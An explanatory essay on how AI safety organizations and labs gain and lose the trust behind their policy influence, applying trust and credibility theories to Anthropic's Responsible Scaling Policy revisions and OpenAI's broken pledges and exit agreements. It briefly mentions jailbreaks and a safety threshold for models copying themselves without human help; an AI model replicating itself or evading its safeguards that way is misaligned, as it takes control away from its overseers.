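# How AI Safety Organizations Gain and Lose the Trust That Policy Influence Depends On

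## What it means to treat trust as a resource

AI safety policy consists of the laws, standards and voluntary promises that aim to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Many of the organizations pressing for it say that reducing severe AI risk is one of their main purposes. These safety-focused actors include advocacy nonprofits, evaluators that test models for dangerous abilities, and some of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. None of them can pass laws, so their influence depends on whether other people believe what they say about a technology that few outsiders can inspect. The labs among them also make their money by selling that technology.

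An exchange from November 2025 shows how the selling can get in the way of the believing. Anthropic, the frontier lab that has made the most explicit claim to safety credibility, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, took the report as proof that AI regulation had to become a national priority at once. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, answered him in public: "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." Regulatory capture means regulation that ends up serving the firms it should restrain. LeCun called the studies behind the alarm dubious, but he also supplied a motive: frightened lawmakers would regulate freely downloadable models out of existence, to the benefit of companies such as Anthropic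 that keep theirs closed. (Meta released models of the kind he was defending, so he had an interest too.)

People in AI policy tend to describe such episodes as if credibility were money. They say a lab "spends" its credibility on a bill or "burns" it on a product launch. The metaphor is older than the AI debate, and the writers it comes from disagree about what a speaker spends and whether the speaker has less of it afterward.

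### Trust, trustworthiness and credibility

Research on organizations usually starts with the definition of trust in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the party. A Senate aide who drafts a bill around a lab's risk estimate therefore trusts the lab far more than one who pastes the estimate into a memo that nobody will read, because the first aide has more to lose if the estimate is wrong.

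Trustworthiness is whether a party deserves to be relied on, whatever anyone thinks of it. Mayer and colleagues mostly discuss how trustworthy a party looks to the person trusting it. A party can look more or less trustworthy than it is, and much of the argument about AI labs concerns that gap. Credibility is narrower than trust and means the degree to which an audience believes what a speaker says and promises. Mayer and colleagues trace the standard analysis to studies at Yale by Hovland, Janis and Kelley (1953), who found that credibility depended on expertise and on whether the speaker had a motive to lie. LeCun's reply to Murphy was about motive.

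Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from both cooperation and predictability. People will work with someone they distrust if a third party stands ready to punish cheating. To show that predictability is not enough for trust, they give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news, so nobody brings any. Similarly, a lawmaker who feels sure that a lab will always lobby for its own revenue can predict what the lab will do without trusting it.

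Mayer and colleagues then give three grounds for judging a party trustworthy. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a lab may know more than anyone about how its models behave and very little about how a statute works. Benevolence is the belief that the party wants to do good to the truster, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity is the belief that the party holds to principles the truster finds acceptable. A firm whose only principle was profit at any cost would not meet this standard unless the truster accepted that principle. Evidence of integrity includes consistent past conduct, a match between words and actions, and credible reports from third parties.

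A commercial lab with a safety mission almost automatically scores well on ability, because building frontier models gives it expertise. The same business puts its goodwill in doubt, because an observer can't easily tell goodwill from marketing when both would lead the lab to say the same thing. Trust in the lab therefore depends much more on its integrity. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the truster has learned much about the other side's goodwill, and most lawmakers are still at that stage with AI companies. They also allow that a perceived lack of any one of the three can undermine trust. But they treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and don't specify how low each can fall before trust fails.

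Their model concerned trust between two individuals inside an organization, so applying it to a senator and a company stretches it. Within organizations, it has some empirical support. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees of a firm for 14 months. Over nine of those months, they compared staff under a new appraisal system, which employees found more acceptable, with staff who were not under it. Trust in top management rose among those with the new system because the change improved their view of management on the three grounds of ability, benevolence and integrity. So an organization can raise trust by changing what it does, at least among people who deal with it every day.

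### Who does the trusting

Different groups trust an organization to different degrees because they rely on it for different things. Lawmakers and their staff need technical facts that they have no time to check, and a mistake can lead to a bad law. Employees see more of a lab's conduct than any outsider does. Many joined for the mission, and they can resign or speak out if they stop believing in it. The safety community (the researchers, nonprofits, donors and writers who work on AI risk) decides whether to defend a lab, advise it or send it recruits. Rival labs' trust matters when a company offers to slow down if others do the same, because the offer has no effect unless competitors believe it.

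The public is the largest audience and the furthest from the evidence. A 2024 study contradicted psychologists' long-held view that laypeople rely on trust in the authorities when they feel ignorant about a hazard. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues tried to replicate the founding study for that view with 1,070 participants and 33 hazards. Their exploratory analyses, which they had not fully planned in advance, suggested that trust may matter more where people feel they lack personal control over a threat. If that holds up, teaching the public more about AI would not remove its need to trust somebody, because knowing how a model works gives an ordinary person no control over what a lab does with it.

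These audiences can react in opposite ways on the same day, as Murphy and LeCun did to a single report. A lab that endorses a strict bill may win the safety community's trust while reinforcing its rivals' belief that it wants to keep them out of the market.

### Credits and points

The idea that social standing works like a bank balance comes from the social psychologist Edwin Hollander. In *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, Hollander (1958) sought to explain why leaders seem to conform closely to their group's norms and yet have the most freedom to change them. He argued that they conform first and gain the freedom later. A newcomer who meets the group's expectations and proves competent at its work builds up good impressions among the other members. Hollander called these impressions idiosyncrasy credits and measured them by how far the person can depart from the group's expectations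 before it imposes sanctions. Each departure uses up credits, and a grave one uses up more than a slight one. When no credits are left, the group stops regarding the person as a member.

Hollander held that a person has a separate balance of credit in every group, so an AI lab's credit with the safety community gives it none with a rival's engineers. He also proposed that a member with high status loses less credit for a given offence than a marginal member does. But he made an exception for expectations attached to the leader's own role, where the leader has less room to deviate and the group has to see the leader's commitment to it as sincere. A company known for safety might therefore lose little credit for an eccentric position on copyright but a lot for a lapse on safety, even one that nobody would remark on in a competitor. Hollander's article was theoretical and reported no experiment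 of its own, and he conceded that it was only an approximation to treat credit as a single balance that a person knows and can draw on.

Peter Wildeford, who later worked on AI policy, reached a similar idea without knowing of Hollander's. Wildeford (2014) wrote *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely* for readers of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, and for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. These readers held many unusual opinions. Wildeford argued that an advocate who urges friends to give away half their income, become vegan, have their bodies frozen at death and campaign for open borders will meet resistance on all of it, and would do better to choose one cause and look ordinary otherwise. He suggested backing conventional policies that were almost as good as radical ones,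 and even wondered whether effective altruists should leave AI risk to a specialist institute and talk about it less elsewhere.

Wildeford warned that the evidence for all this was not strong, and a commenter soon pointed him to Hollander's term. Other readers objected that behavior one group finds eccentric can signal membership in another, and that people can earn more points by being useful. The second objection is closer to Hollander's idea than to Wildeford's title, because Hollander's credits come from conduct and can grow, whereas a "set amount" can only be rationed. Someone with a fixed budget should choose causes carefully, while someone who can earn more should first do something the audience values.

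### Sobel's model: belief as something to cash in

Hollander and Wildeford both assume a speaker who means well and holds unpopular views. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel modelled a listener who cannot tell whether the speaker means well. The speaker is either a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The two meet over repeated rounds, some of which matter more than others. In each round, the speaker learns a fact and reports on it, and the listener acts on the report and then finds out whether it was true.

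In Sobel's model, a friend tells the truth, but an enemy can choose to lie. Lying brings an immediate gain, which is larger when the stakes are high and when the listener is inclined to believe. It also exposes the enemy, and the listener then ignores everything the enemy says. So while little is at stake, an enemy does better to behave like a friend and remain believable for later rounds. When the gain from deceiving exceeds the value of all the chances still to come, the enemy lies and, in Sobel's phrase, cashes in.

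A short calculation shows how belief builds up on the way there. Let *p* be the probability that the listener gives to the speaker being a friend, and let *q* be the probability that an enemy would tell the truth in this round. After a report that turns out true, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be a friend, who never lies, or an enemy, who tells the truth half the time. One true report raises the probability that the speaker is a friend to two thirds, a second raises it to four fifths, and a third to eight ninths, so each adds less than the one before. A single proven lie at any point lowers it to zero.

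If *q* equals one in the formula, meaning that even an enemy would certainly tell the truth in this round, the new probability equals the old. The listener's trust grows only when the speaker tells the truth in a situation where an enemy might well have lied. This is why students of credibility look for costly signals, which are acts that an insincere actor would be unlikely to take. A lab that publishes safety research which also helps to sell its product gives a listener like Sobel's little evidence of its sincerity, and turning down revenue would be stronger evidence.

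Sobel's theory fits an AI company in some ways and badly in others. He described it as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts, and a lab's voluntary safety commitments fit that description fairly closely. But the listener in his model learns the truth after every round, whereas a warning about catastrophe may go unconfirmed for years, and may never be confirmed if safeguards work. He also assumes that the speaker is permanently a friend or an enemy, though a company's aims can shift as it takes on investors and customers. Finally, his speaker has only one hidden trait. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a model of people delegating decisions to AI systems, gives the speaker two, honesty and ability. That distinction matters for AI forecasts too, because a failed prediction may come from a liar or from an honest forecaster who got it wrong.

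Later work also disagrees with Sobel about whether the damage is permanent. In models of his type, as Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarize them, the sender usually builds trust first, then exploits it and destroys it for good. In *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026), the sender instead follows a rule borrowed from inventory control. When trust falls below a lower threshold, the sender reports bad quality truthfully until trust climbs to an upper threshold. The sender then passes off bad quality as good until trust drops below the lower threshold again. An observer who sees a middling level of trust therefore cannot tell from that level alone whether the sender is rebuilding trust or cheating.

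"Spending credibility" has two meanings, and people who use the phrase seldom specify which they mean. In Hollander's sense, a loyal member uses up goodwill by saying something unwelcome. In Sobel's model, a disloyal speaker uses up credibility by deceiving people who believe him, which a loyal speaker has nothing to gain from doing. When a lab supports an unpopular bill, its defenders see it as spending credibility in Hollander's sense, while critics like LeCun see it as doing so in Sobel's.

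### Hirschman's objection

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Against Parsimony* (1984) that benevolence and public spirit resemble a skill more than a store of fuel, because they grow with practice and wither if people never use them. He was responding to Dennis Robertson, an older economist, who had argued that economists do a service by economizing on love, since a society that relies on self-interest whenever it can will save its scarce benevolence for the occasions that demand it. Robert Putnam's *Making Democracy Work* (1993) later counted trust among the moral resources that grow with use.

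The objection affects how a safety organization should act. On the fuel view, a nonprofit that privately expects disaster should stay quiet on lesser matters to save its standing for the most important vote. Hirschman's view implies that this silence would leave it with no trust to draw on when that vote came, because nobody would be used to relying on it. Hollander noticed something similar in small groups, where a leader whose followers expect innovation may lose status by being cautious in order to protect it.

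Hirschman also thought that these resources become scarce when a society preaches them and relies on them to excess, so the supply rises with use up to some point and falls beyond it. His view and Sobel's conflict less than they seem to. In Sobel's model, trust also grows through use, because the listener's belief rises when the listener relies on a report and the report proves true. Betrayal destroys that trust. Hirschman also claims that trust declines when it isn't used. Sobel's formula doesn't include this effect, since *p* stays the same when the speaker is silent.

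### What the metaphor requires

Calling trust a resource implies several claims about it, each of which could be false. One is that an organization can deplete it by its own actions. Researchers can test this by showing one group of people a lab's warning alongside news of a promise the lab broke, showing another group only the warning, and comparing how much each group believes it. If the first group believes the warning less, the news may have taught them something true about the lab. In that case, they had trusted the lab too much before, and their lower trust is better for everyone except the lab.

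The metaphor also works only if trust recovers slowly, because a resource that replenished itself overnight would not need guarding. The test is to compare the trust lost in a breach with the trust gained from a comparable good act, and to measure how long recovery takes. Many writers go further and assert an asymmetry principle, that trust is easier to destroy than to create. Sobel's calculations give that result for lies the listener can verify, but most accusations against AI companies are less clear-cut than a verified lie. The employees Mayer and Davis studied came to trust their managers more within nine months, but they saw the effects of the change every day, whereas a member of Congress may hear from a lab a few times a year.

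Hirschman disputes the last requirement, that the supply is limited, which is also the hardest to test. If Wildeford was right, an organization that campaigns for two unpopular measures should persuade fewer people of each than if it campaigned for only one, and groups that kept quiet for years should get a better hearing when they finally speak. Hirschman's account implies that the quiet groups should get a worse one. A fair comparison would have to account for organizations choosing when to speak, and for the possibility that the outspoken ones had more credibility to begin with. It would also have to establish whose supply of trust is running down, since an audience that judges safety advocates as a group may trust all of them less because of one organization's campaign.

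## The view that commercial decisions use up safety credibility

A company gains support as soon as it makes a safety promise, usually long before it has to give anything up to keep the promise. Recruits join, and critics who might have pressed for a law give the company time. People who think AI labs are using up their credibility argue that, because of this delay, a lab that drops a safety promise for commercial reasons has already benefited from it. They conclude that the lab owes something in return, even if dropping the promise was the right decision.

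Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind LessWrong, took this position after Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy in February 2026. He thought the old policy had been unworkable from the start and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he added that "if you break promises you should be held accountable". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him and agreed in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Mowshowitz observed that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to halt its work purely because it had once said it would, but he held that a good reason for breaking a promise did not exempt the company from the consequences.

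The practical argument behind this is that if audiences forgave every breach the company considered justified, a promise would last only as long as the company agreed with it. Outsiders would learn only the company's current opinion from it. Similarly, in Sobel's model, an audience's belief in a speaker grows only when the speaker keeps their word in a situation where an insincere speaker might not. Courts do not enforce most voluntary safety promises, so public anger at a breach, which Zvi called the enforcement mechanism, is much of what makes the next promise credible.

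### The frontier that Anthropic would not push

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a lab that would put safety first, which raised the worry that another lab would speed up the AI race. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's public answer, argued that some safety research needs the largest models and admitted that such research might hasten the release of dangerous technology. Anthropic generally did not publish its capabilities work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for research, and began releasing it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic called this a balancing act, a weaker commitment than a pledge to stay behind its rivals.

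People heard something firmer in private. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the essay *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front "but not at the actual front". Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, came away from a conversation with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believing there was a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous essayist Gwern described a talk with Amodei in October 2022, from which Gwern understood that Anthropic would train frontier models for research, release only second-best ones, and wait for somebody else to move first.

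Then in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, announcing that its top model was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Commenters under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post defending the release, compared that wording with what Moskovitz had understood. Some doubted that the model was far ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 and attributed the wording to the marketing department. Another replied that nobody could hold an organization to anything if its public statements did not count as evidence. The post argued that a second strong lab would split investors' money and weaken OpenAI's pricing power, which may be true but doesn't affect whether Anthropic had promised otherwise.

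Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied in the comments, speaking for himself. He wrote that he had talked regularly with senior staff before he joined in 2023 and had basically never heard of such a promise. He thought the belief came from "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone". A critic countered that a different employee had called the idea widespread in 2022. Hubinger, who had seen that employee's message, said the critic had misdescribed it and that staff at the time had voiced general thoughts about strategy.

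The critics' evidence is almost all recollection. One LessWrong user remembered reading Moskovitz's statement before it disappeared from the web, and Gwern came forward only after Moskovitz had, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Still, two well-informed people left conversations with Amodei believing nearly the same thing, which makes pure rumor unlikely but doesn't settle whether he made a promise or described a plan. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, probably gives the fairest assessment. It says restraint at the frontier was definitely Anthropic's "vibe" around 2022, though "not a hard public commitment", and faults the company mainly for never clarifying the matter.

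That last charge doesn't depend on what Amodei said. Zvi had shared the impression himself, and argued that Anthropic must have known how many people held it and that some were basing career decisions on it. He pointed out that by 2026 its models were plainly at the frontier. One commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* expected the pattern to repeat with the company's written safety policy. The commenter predicted that readers would one day expect a pause, and that Anthropic would answer that it had never said exactly which safeguards it needed. In the commenter's view, the company would then have benefited from seeming more cautious than it was, without having lied.

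### The promise to pause

The written policy was the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), for which the evidence is much better because the company published every version. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, modeled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its models at the time at level 2. A model that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of copying itself without human help, would count as level 3 and need much stronger security and protections against misuse. Anthropic did not yet define level 4 but committed to defining the level 4 tests before training a level 3 model.

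This was an if-then commitment, in which a set capability would trigger set safeguards. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It expected the requirements for level 3 to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. A footnote allowed the company to relax a model's safety level if defenses improved or dangerous information became widely available, but not because other companies' models were dangerous too. Anthropic said it ruled out that justification to avoid a race to the bottom.

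Anthropic promoted its commitment to pause in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government. The company described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as something it was "unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Anthropic said from the beginning that it would update the policy as it learned more. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), also point to a clause in the first version under which Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe. Version 2.0, of October 2024, made this exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge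 the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation. Williams and Freund observe that this made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

Few readers seem to have noticed, and Anthropic did little to help them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, still opens by calling the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That version is dated March 31, 2025, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, later wrote that staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January of that year. This doesn't prove bad faith, since companies discuss many changes they never make, and the board approved this one only shortly before its release. But for another year, people outside the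 company kept relying on language that some employees already wanted to retire.

Parts of the policy worked. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its level 3 protections, including filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. But earlier that month, it had narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Zvi had such episodes in mind when he complained that Anthropic changed requirements when they became inconvenient, though he thought openly rewriting the policy was more honest than quietly editing it just before a release.

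### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the general promise to pause. It split the old list of safeguards in two. One part covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing level 3 protections. The other recommends safeguards for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

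Anthropic described the reason as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It therefore withdrew the promise before having to act on it, and no one has shown that it released a model the old rules would have prohibited.

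In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained in more detail what had gone wrong. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, this would be clear enough to persuade governments and other labs to act. In biology, its models came to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models arrived before such studies ended. Meanwhile, US federal policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and RAND had described the strictest security standard in its study of model theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have solved its problem by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would pass them, but had rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

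Anthropic replaced the promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports and an approval requirement for some of those reports. The roadmap lists goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic publicly grades its progress towards them. The company says that these goals are not hard commitments, but that it will try not to weaken one merely because it has failed to reach it. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If that explanation relies heavily on the argument that other labs' models are dangerous anyway, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission.

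The third is external review, which at first was compulsory only if two conditions were met. The model had to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, and the public version of the report had to leave out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic's executives, board or trust would decide whether the report left out such information. The company has since tightened this a little. From April 2026, the trust could request an external review and had to approve the choice of reviewers, according to the company's log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

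Anthropic would still delay a model in two situations. The first is if it had built, or was about to build, a model of that very high capability and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon do the same. It would then wait until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. The second is if it had strong evidence that every competitor at that level could make such an argument. It would then wait until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. Neither condition covers a close race with one careless rival, which is the case critics worry about most. An amendment in April 2026 added that Anthropic, like any company, remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

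According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards and let the company lower them if rivals were careless, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards for future models and raises them if rivals are careful or Anthropic has a clear lead. Both researchers reacted badly at first but viewed the change more favorably after reading the policy closely, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept, and they valued the reports on internal models, which no other lab produced in such a structured way. They also worried that Anthropic would be evaluating itself, and that other labs would copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

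### What "commitment" meant

In the argument that followed, Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast. By his account, when he pressed them about the frontier, they replied that whatever anyone had vaguely said about capabilities, the RSP was an explicit commitment to which he should hold them. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. These conversations were private, so outsiders have only his word for them. Ruben Bloom, another longtime LessWrong member, also said that employees had reassured him, in 2022 about the frontier and later by citing the RSP, and that neither assurance had held.

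Habryka could also point to a written reply from Hubinger. In 2023 a critic had complained that the RSP left it unclear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear", pointed to the bold type on the second page, and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes".

When critics brought up this exchange again in 2026, Hubinger said they were misreading him. He had argued that the text drew clear lines, which it did, but never that Anthropic could not move them. He added that he had always expected scaling policies to work by becoming regulation. He now thought such regulation extremely unlikely, so he believed people should put less faith in that plan, and he saw the new policy's emphasis on transparency as a reasonable substitute. Habryka replied that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can rewrite the condition at will.

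Hubinger is right on the narrow point of what he wrote, and even Thomas, who was critical of his own company, thought the quotation was a poor example. But the critic in 2023 had asked when Anthropic would really stop, and a reader of Hubinger's answer would have concluded that the document answered that question.

Holden Karnofsky made the fullest defense. He had helped develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and later joined Anthropic, where he led the work on version 3.0. Some of his critics pointed out that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky said the aims were to push companies to prepare safeguards in time, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. In its first post on the subject, METR had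 recommended an escape clause for a developer whose rivals rushed ahead. Karnofsky wished the original RSP had not come across so strongly as a unilateral promise.

Karnofsky's second argument was that rigid promises, made before anyone understands the problem, distort later decisions. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to secure the models against state-backed thieves by then except by stopping development, possibly for years, or by something nearly as drastic. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have been ruinous, so everyone had a reason to conclude that it had not. He thought people would write more honest risk reports if an honest answer did not shut the company down. He also wanted staff to work on the most useful feasible precautions instead of trying to meet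 a standard they were bound to miss.

He had evidence that softer pressure could work. Making Claude resist jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, was a hard but achievable target. It needed help from many busy teams, and he believed the effort would have fallen short without the RSP. But on security, the policy had pushed staff toward a few specific measures of mixed value.

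This is a good argument that the 2023 promise was a mistake, and Habryka agrees that it was, but it is a weaker argument that breaking the promise should have no consequences. Karnofsky himself thinks these policies work because companies try hard to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a standard they have publicly set. Yet he also hoped that readers would judge each revision on its merits and not assume that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. If they all did so, a company that relaxed its roadmap would have little to be embarrassed about. Zvi made roughly this objection, and added that aspirations do some good but are weak protection against a company later changing its mind.

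Karnofsky's record on the subject is also mixed. Habryka said the charge of overstating the policy did not apply to him. Another LessWrong user then quoted a sentence from Karnofsky's report on if-then commitments. The sentence described developers delaying AI "if needed" until safeguards were ready and did not mention what rivals did, but the report discussed escape clauses later.

Thomas gave the most useful testimony, because it went against his employer's interest and his own. He thought version 3.0 was an improvement, but he wrote that the first RSP and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than the company now held. He wrote that this reflected poor judgment and that he was among those who had acted poorly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, had asked whether Anthropic used the stronger reading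 to dismiss critics, to recruit safety-minded staff, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were considering harder rules. Thomas expected that it had been used to dismiss critics to some extent. He said the RSP had played a part in recruitment, though talk of staying off the frontier had mattered more. He disputed that it had been used to argue for voluntary commitments over harder rules, because he had understood the policy as a way to make regulation more likely by showing that its methods worked.

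Some people without friends at the company also held the stronger reading. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, described the old policy in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* as a pledge to stop building models whose capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them.

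### Broken promises and changes of plan

Companies often change their plans, and not every change breaks a promise. A change does so when the company invited others to rely on the plan and did not tell them it would change in the circumstances that later arose. No one can now establish what Amodei invited his listeners to rely on when he talked about staying off the frontier, so it remains unproven that Anthropic broke a promise.

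The RSP is a clearer case. Anthropic called it a public commitment and named the pause as its leading feature. It reserved the right to revise the policy, and Karnofsky says he always expected drastic changes, as happens with most new projects. But in 2023 the company specifically refused to treat other labs' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, and the main reason it gave for version 3.0 was the behavior of other labs. One fair objection is that Anthropic had already publicly withdrawn much of that refusal in October 2024. But the 2024 clause applied when a rival was at or near a threshold, and it required Anthropic to raise the alarm with the government. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to reach the threshold first. The company therefore broke its promise in two steps, and it did so openly in the second.

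It is harder to tell whether this used up any trust, because some of the loudest critics had none to begin with. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the faintest credence in the RSP. When a LessWrong reader asked where he had predicted its failure, the best answer came from another user who remembered a 2024 conversation in front of about thirty people, so the skeptics also rely on memory. People who had trusted Anthropic provide better evidence. One reader of Zvi's post no longer took anything from Anthropic at face value, and Williams and Freund also report that some people lost trust. They belong to a small, attentive community, and nobody appears to have measured the effect on anyone outside it.

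Even in this case, Anthropic kept some credibility. Zvi gave it credit for refusing the Pentagon's terms, and put more hope in a stand a lab takes today than in one it says it will take later. He asked the company to say "intending" instead of "committed", and said a long and costly pause would change his mind. He thought the damage extended beyond one company, because evaluators had built their work on the idea that a failed test would trigger a response. Williams and Freund thought a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for the regulation that would solve it.

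The reader who had lost faith in Anthropic objected that people were punishing it for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which in this reader's opinion laughed at the idea of safety. This is a difficulty for the whole view, because if people punish only the labs that make promises and break them, the easiest way for a lab to avoid punishment is to promise nothing.

### OpenAI's promises

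OpenAI did make promises, though, and its critics cite several. In July 2023 it announced a team for "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over four years. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, and every team in a lab competes for it. In May 2024 both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

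Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That August he wrote that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This differed from the original promise because work such as filtering a product's outputs could now count. The original pledge is on record, but the evidence that OpenAI fell short of it comes from Leike's statement and *Fortune*'s unnamed sources, and OpenAI has never published an accounting that would settle the question. If the reports are right, this is a clearer breach than anything in the RSP dispute, since OpenAI had given a figure and a purpose without making the pledge conditional on its rivals' actions.

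Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign exit agreements promising never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreements existed, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. In one of the field's best examples of a costly signal, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign although he expected to forfeit about 85% of his family's net worth.

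Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known of the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former employees from the agreements. The episode matters because lawmakers and the public rely on former employees to tell them whether a lab keeps its word.

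That July, Habryka disclosed that Anthropic had used similar agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them, and that anyone who had signed was free to say so. He described some earlier agreements as unclear about whether signers could disclose them, but Neel Nanda, a former employee, said his had explicitly forbidden it. In its 2026 RSP, Anthropic commits not to use such clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns.

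OpenAI's restructuring is closer to a change of plan. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a commercial arm that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. In December 2024 it proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would give up control. Former employees and other critics objected that people had donated money and taken jobs relying on the old arrangement. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring that October, with the nonprofit holding about 26% of a new public benefit corporation and appointing its board.

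OpenAI argued that its mission needed far more capital than its founders had expected, that investors wanted ordinary shares, and that its nonprofit would hold a stake that made it one of the richest philanthropies in the world. It negotiated openly with the officials responsible for charities and gave way on control. But the critics are right that it broke a promise when it abolished the cap on investors' returns, which it had once presented as a guarantee that extraordinary profits would go to humanity and not to shareholders.

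OpenAI broke no promise when it subpoenaed several of its nonprofit critics in 2025. It demanded their documents while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early backer who opposed its restructuring. One of the nonprofits was Encode, a small group that was supporting a California AI safety bill. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home during dinner with a subpoena for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk's position and that the company wanted to know who was funding it. Calvin said Musk was not funding Encode.

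A litigant may ask who is behind a brief, but answering that question does not obviously require a critic's correspondence about a state bill. The subpoenas gave observers a reason to doubt OpenAI's benevolence, in Mayer and colleagues' sense, toward the people who scrutinize it, whether or not those observers thought OpenAI was honest. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, evidently saw the danger. He wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so.

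## The view that commercial standing and compromise earn influence

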